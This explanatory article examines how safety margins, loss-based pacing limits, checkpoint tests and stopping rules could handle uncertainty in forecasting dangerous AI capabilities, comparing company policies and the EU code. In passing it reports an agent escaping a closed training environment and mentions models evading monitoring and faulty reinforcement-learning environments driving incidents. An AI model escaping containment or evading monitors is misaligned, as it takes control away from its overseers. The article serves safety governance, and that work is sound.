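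Aircraft engineers have more test data, so they can set a statistical requirement. Under the US rules that Raboin cites, if the failure of one part would endanger the aircraft, engineers must show with 95% confidence that 99% of the material meets the strength they designed for. For parts with a backup, the 99% requirement drops to 90%. A separate rule requires a safety factor of 1.5 on loads. Nobody can build a large model hundreds of times to get comparable data.

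### Starting from the smallest effect

Before the TGN1412 trial, researchers usually set a drug's first human dose by taking the highest dose that did animals no harm and dividing it by a safety factor. After the trial, the European Medicines Agency issued guidance in 2007 that changed the starting point for higher-risk drugs. It told researchers to consider the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, which they could estimate partly from tests on human cells. It also advised them to leave time between dosing each of the first volunteers.

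Researchers can use this rule without knowing what dose is harmful, but they must know which effect to look for, their laboratory tests must be able to detect it, and a mild effect must appear at a lower dose than a severe one.

An AI developer could follow the same approach by limiting a new model to a few tools and a few supervised users, then widening access while watching for the first sign of a dangerous skill. For the ten-step attack, that sign would be progress on individual steps, because a model that succeeds at each step half the time completes only about one attack in 1,000.

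### What companies and the EU require

Anthropic used to time its safety tests partly by effective compute, which is the computation in a training run adjusted for improvements in method. A run with twice the computation and a method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. It required a new full assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last one or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Staff also made informal forecasts of how much results might improve before the next round of tests.

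The fourfold trigger limited how far a model could advance between assessments. It provided a safety margin only if the tests gave a warning early enough that a model with four times the effective compute would still be below the dangerous level.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that framework with a substantially different one on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is built around risk reports, external review of those reports, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". It separately lists recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix contains commitments related to competitors. A risk report can cover much more evidence than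 a compute multiple, but outsiders will find its broad judgements harder to check than a fixed number.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next tests. These thresholds serve as safety margins, though Google DeepMind did not derive them from a record of past forecasting errors.

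The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the method described here. Companies that sign it agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and they can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin, which should allow for later gains in ability, tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one thing to consider. It doesn't set a size for the margin, so a company with no scored forecasts has little to base one on.

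### Common limits measured by loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not go beyond these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would require proof of adequate safeguards before a company passed each threshold, and would loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

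Developers can predict a new model's loss better than anything else about it, so a company could usually tell before a run whether it was likely to cross the limit. The QMU ratio would include little uncertainty about the forecast but a very large uncertainty about the loss at which danger begins. Even Pachocki's range for the next transformative capabilities, 0.68 to 0.70, spans about seven weeks of progress at OpenAI's rate since February 2026, or eleven months at its earlier rate.

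Kaplan replied on 4 December that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks, one of which is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives the example of GPT-4.5, which scores lower than o3 on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149) but also has a lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure with almost no downside, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. His remaining concern is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model behave in ways its developers don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

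*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still be very capable, but its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite. Auditors would notice this. They would have more trouble with a company that trained its model to do something other than predict the next token, since it might be unclear whether this was cheating or ordinary research. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

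A limit could also make later forecasts worse. Companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, as Lorica also notes. If the limit were then relaxed, or one company broke it, the next large run could use all those methods at once. Larsen and colleagues warn that capabilities could jump most of the way back to the original trend. That run would be new in several ways at once, and forecasts have been least reliable in such cases.

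Even so, they favour the proposal, because a temporary delay is useful unless faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They also think a third party could easily build a shared test text for all companies. thezvi adds that companies' figures needn't be comparable at first, since how the loss changes within one family of models matters most.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests, because Pachocki had himself listed advances outside pretraining as a problem and wanted other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan would add measurements of finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three are more directly related to the possible harm than loss is, but much harder to forecast. Kaplan is right that loss can't be the only limit. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone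 could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which no limit on future pretraining would prevent.

### Other ways to manage the uncertainty

Taking smaller steps reduces the margin a developer needs. Suppose forecasts over a hundredfold increase in computation have the double exponential errors above, with a 99% margin of 10.6. If the typical error, measured in doublings, is half as large over a tenfold increase, each of two tenfold steps needs a margin of 3.3. If instead the errors in the two steps are independent, each step needs a margin of about 5. The intermediate model adds about a tenth to the computing bill and takes time to train and test. Smaller steps help less with an ability that appears abruptly.

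Tests at checkpoints are cheaper, because the developer is training the model anyway. The alarm level has to be far enough below the dangerous level to allow for what the model can gain before the next result arrives. If an ability doubles every six weeks, and the developer tests every four weeks and takes two weeks to analyse the results, the ability can double between one test and the result of the next, so the alarm level should be no more than half the dangerous level. Checkpoints from pretraining don't show what post-training will add, so the developer would also have to post-train some of them, at extra cost.

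Written forecasts require little more than staff time. They don't prevent harm by themselves, but scoring them against results can justify a narrower safety margin later. If a developer finds that 68% of its results fall within a factor of 1.5 of its forecasts, rather than a factor of 2, the 99% margin under the double exponential distribution falls from a factor of 10.6 to 4.0.

Companies can also prepare safeguards for a higher level of capability than they forecast. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. Training can continue while a company builds such safeguards, but the work may prove unnecessary, and filters block some legitimate questions from scientists.

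Of the possible safety margins, stopping sets a developer back the most. OpenAI wrote that in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier called for 60 days.

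A stopping rule needs a condition for starting again. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models than restrict which models companies can create. A company that adopts a stopping rule should write it before the run, when it has less money at stake. The rule should name the measurement, the level that triggers a stop, and the person who decides.

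### Whether wide margins would halt useful work

Wide margins can have serious drawbacks. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months, a margin of 10.6 takes effect about 20 months before a model reaches the dangerous level, and a margin of 3.1 about 10 months before. If all work stopped at that point, people would lose many months of benefits such as medical research, and less cautious companies could take the lead.

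How much margin is worth paying for depends on the costs of both kinds of error. Let C be the cost of taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and L the cost of going ahead without it when the model is dangerous. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + L)

The table converts this into margins, using the two error distributions from the start of the section.

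| L divided by C | Acceptable chance of danger | Margin, normal | Margin, double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 19 | 5% | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 99 | 1% | 5.0 | 10.6 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 8.5 | 43 |

Most forecasts therefore need only a narrow margin, because a bad surprise would cost about as much as the precaution. Even for a severe danger, different precautions should have different margins. Suppose the harm would cost 1,000 units, extra tests 1, new safeguards 10 and a pause 50. Under the double exponential, the developer should run the extra tests when the forecast is within a factor of 43 of the dangerous level, add safeguards within a factor of 11, and pause within a factor of 4, so useful work continues through most of that range.

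These figures hold only if each precaution prevents all the harm. If the safeguards prevent only half of it, their margin falls from 11 to about 7. A shared rule makes a wider margin worthwhile, because each company loses less by pausing if its competitors have to pause too. Altman and Brockman argue that companies need common rules so that cautious ones aren't left behind.

The objection is strongest for the worst harms. If L is a million times C, the double exponential gives a margin of about 2,800, which no useful model could meet. Even a developer whose results fell within a factor of 1.5 of its forecasts 68% of the time would need a margin of about 100. For harms of that size, a developer would do better to focus on protections that still work when the forecast is wrong.
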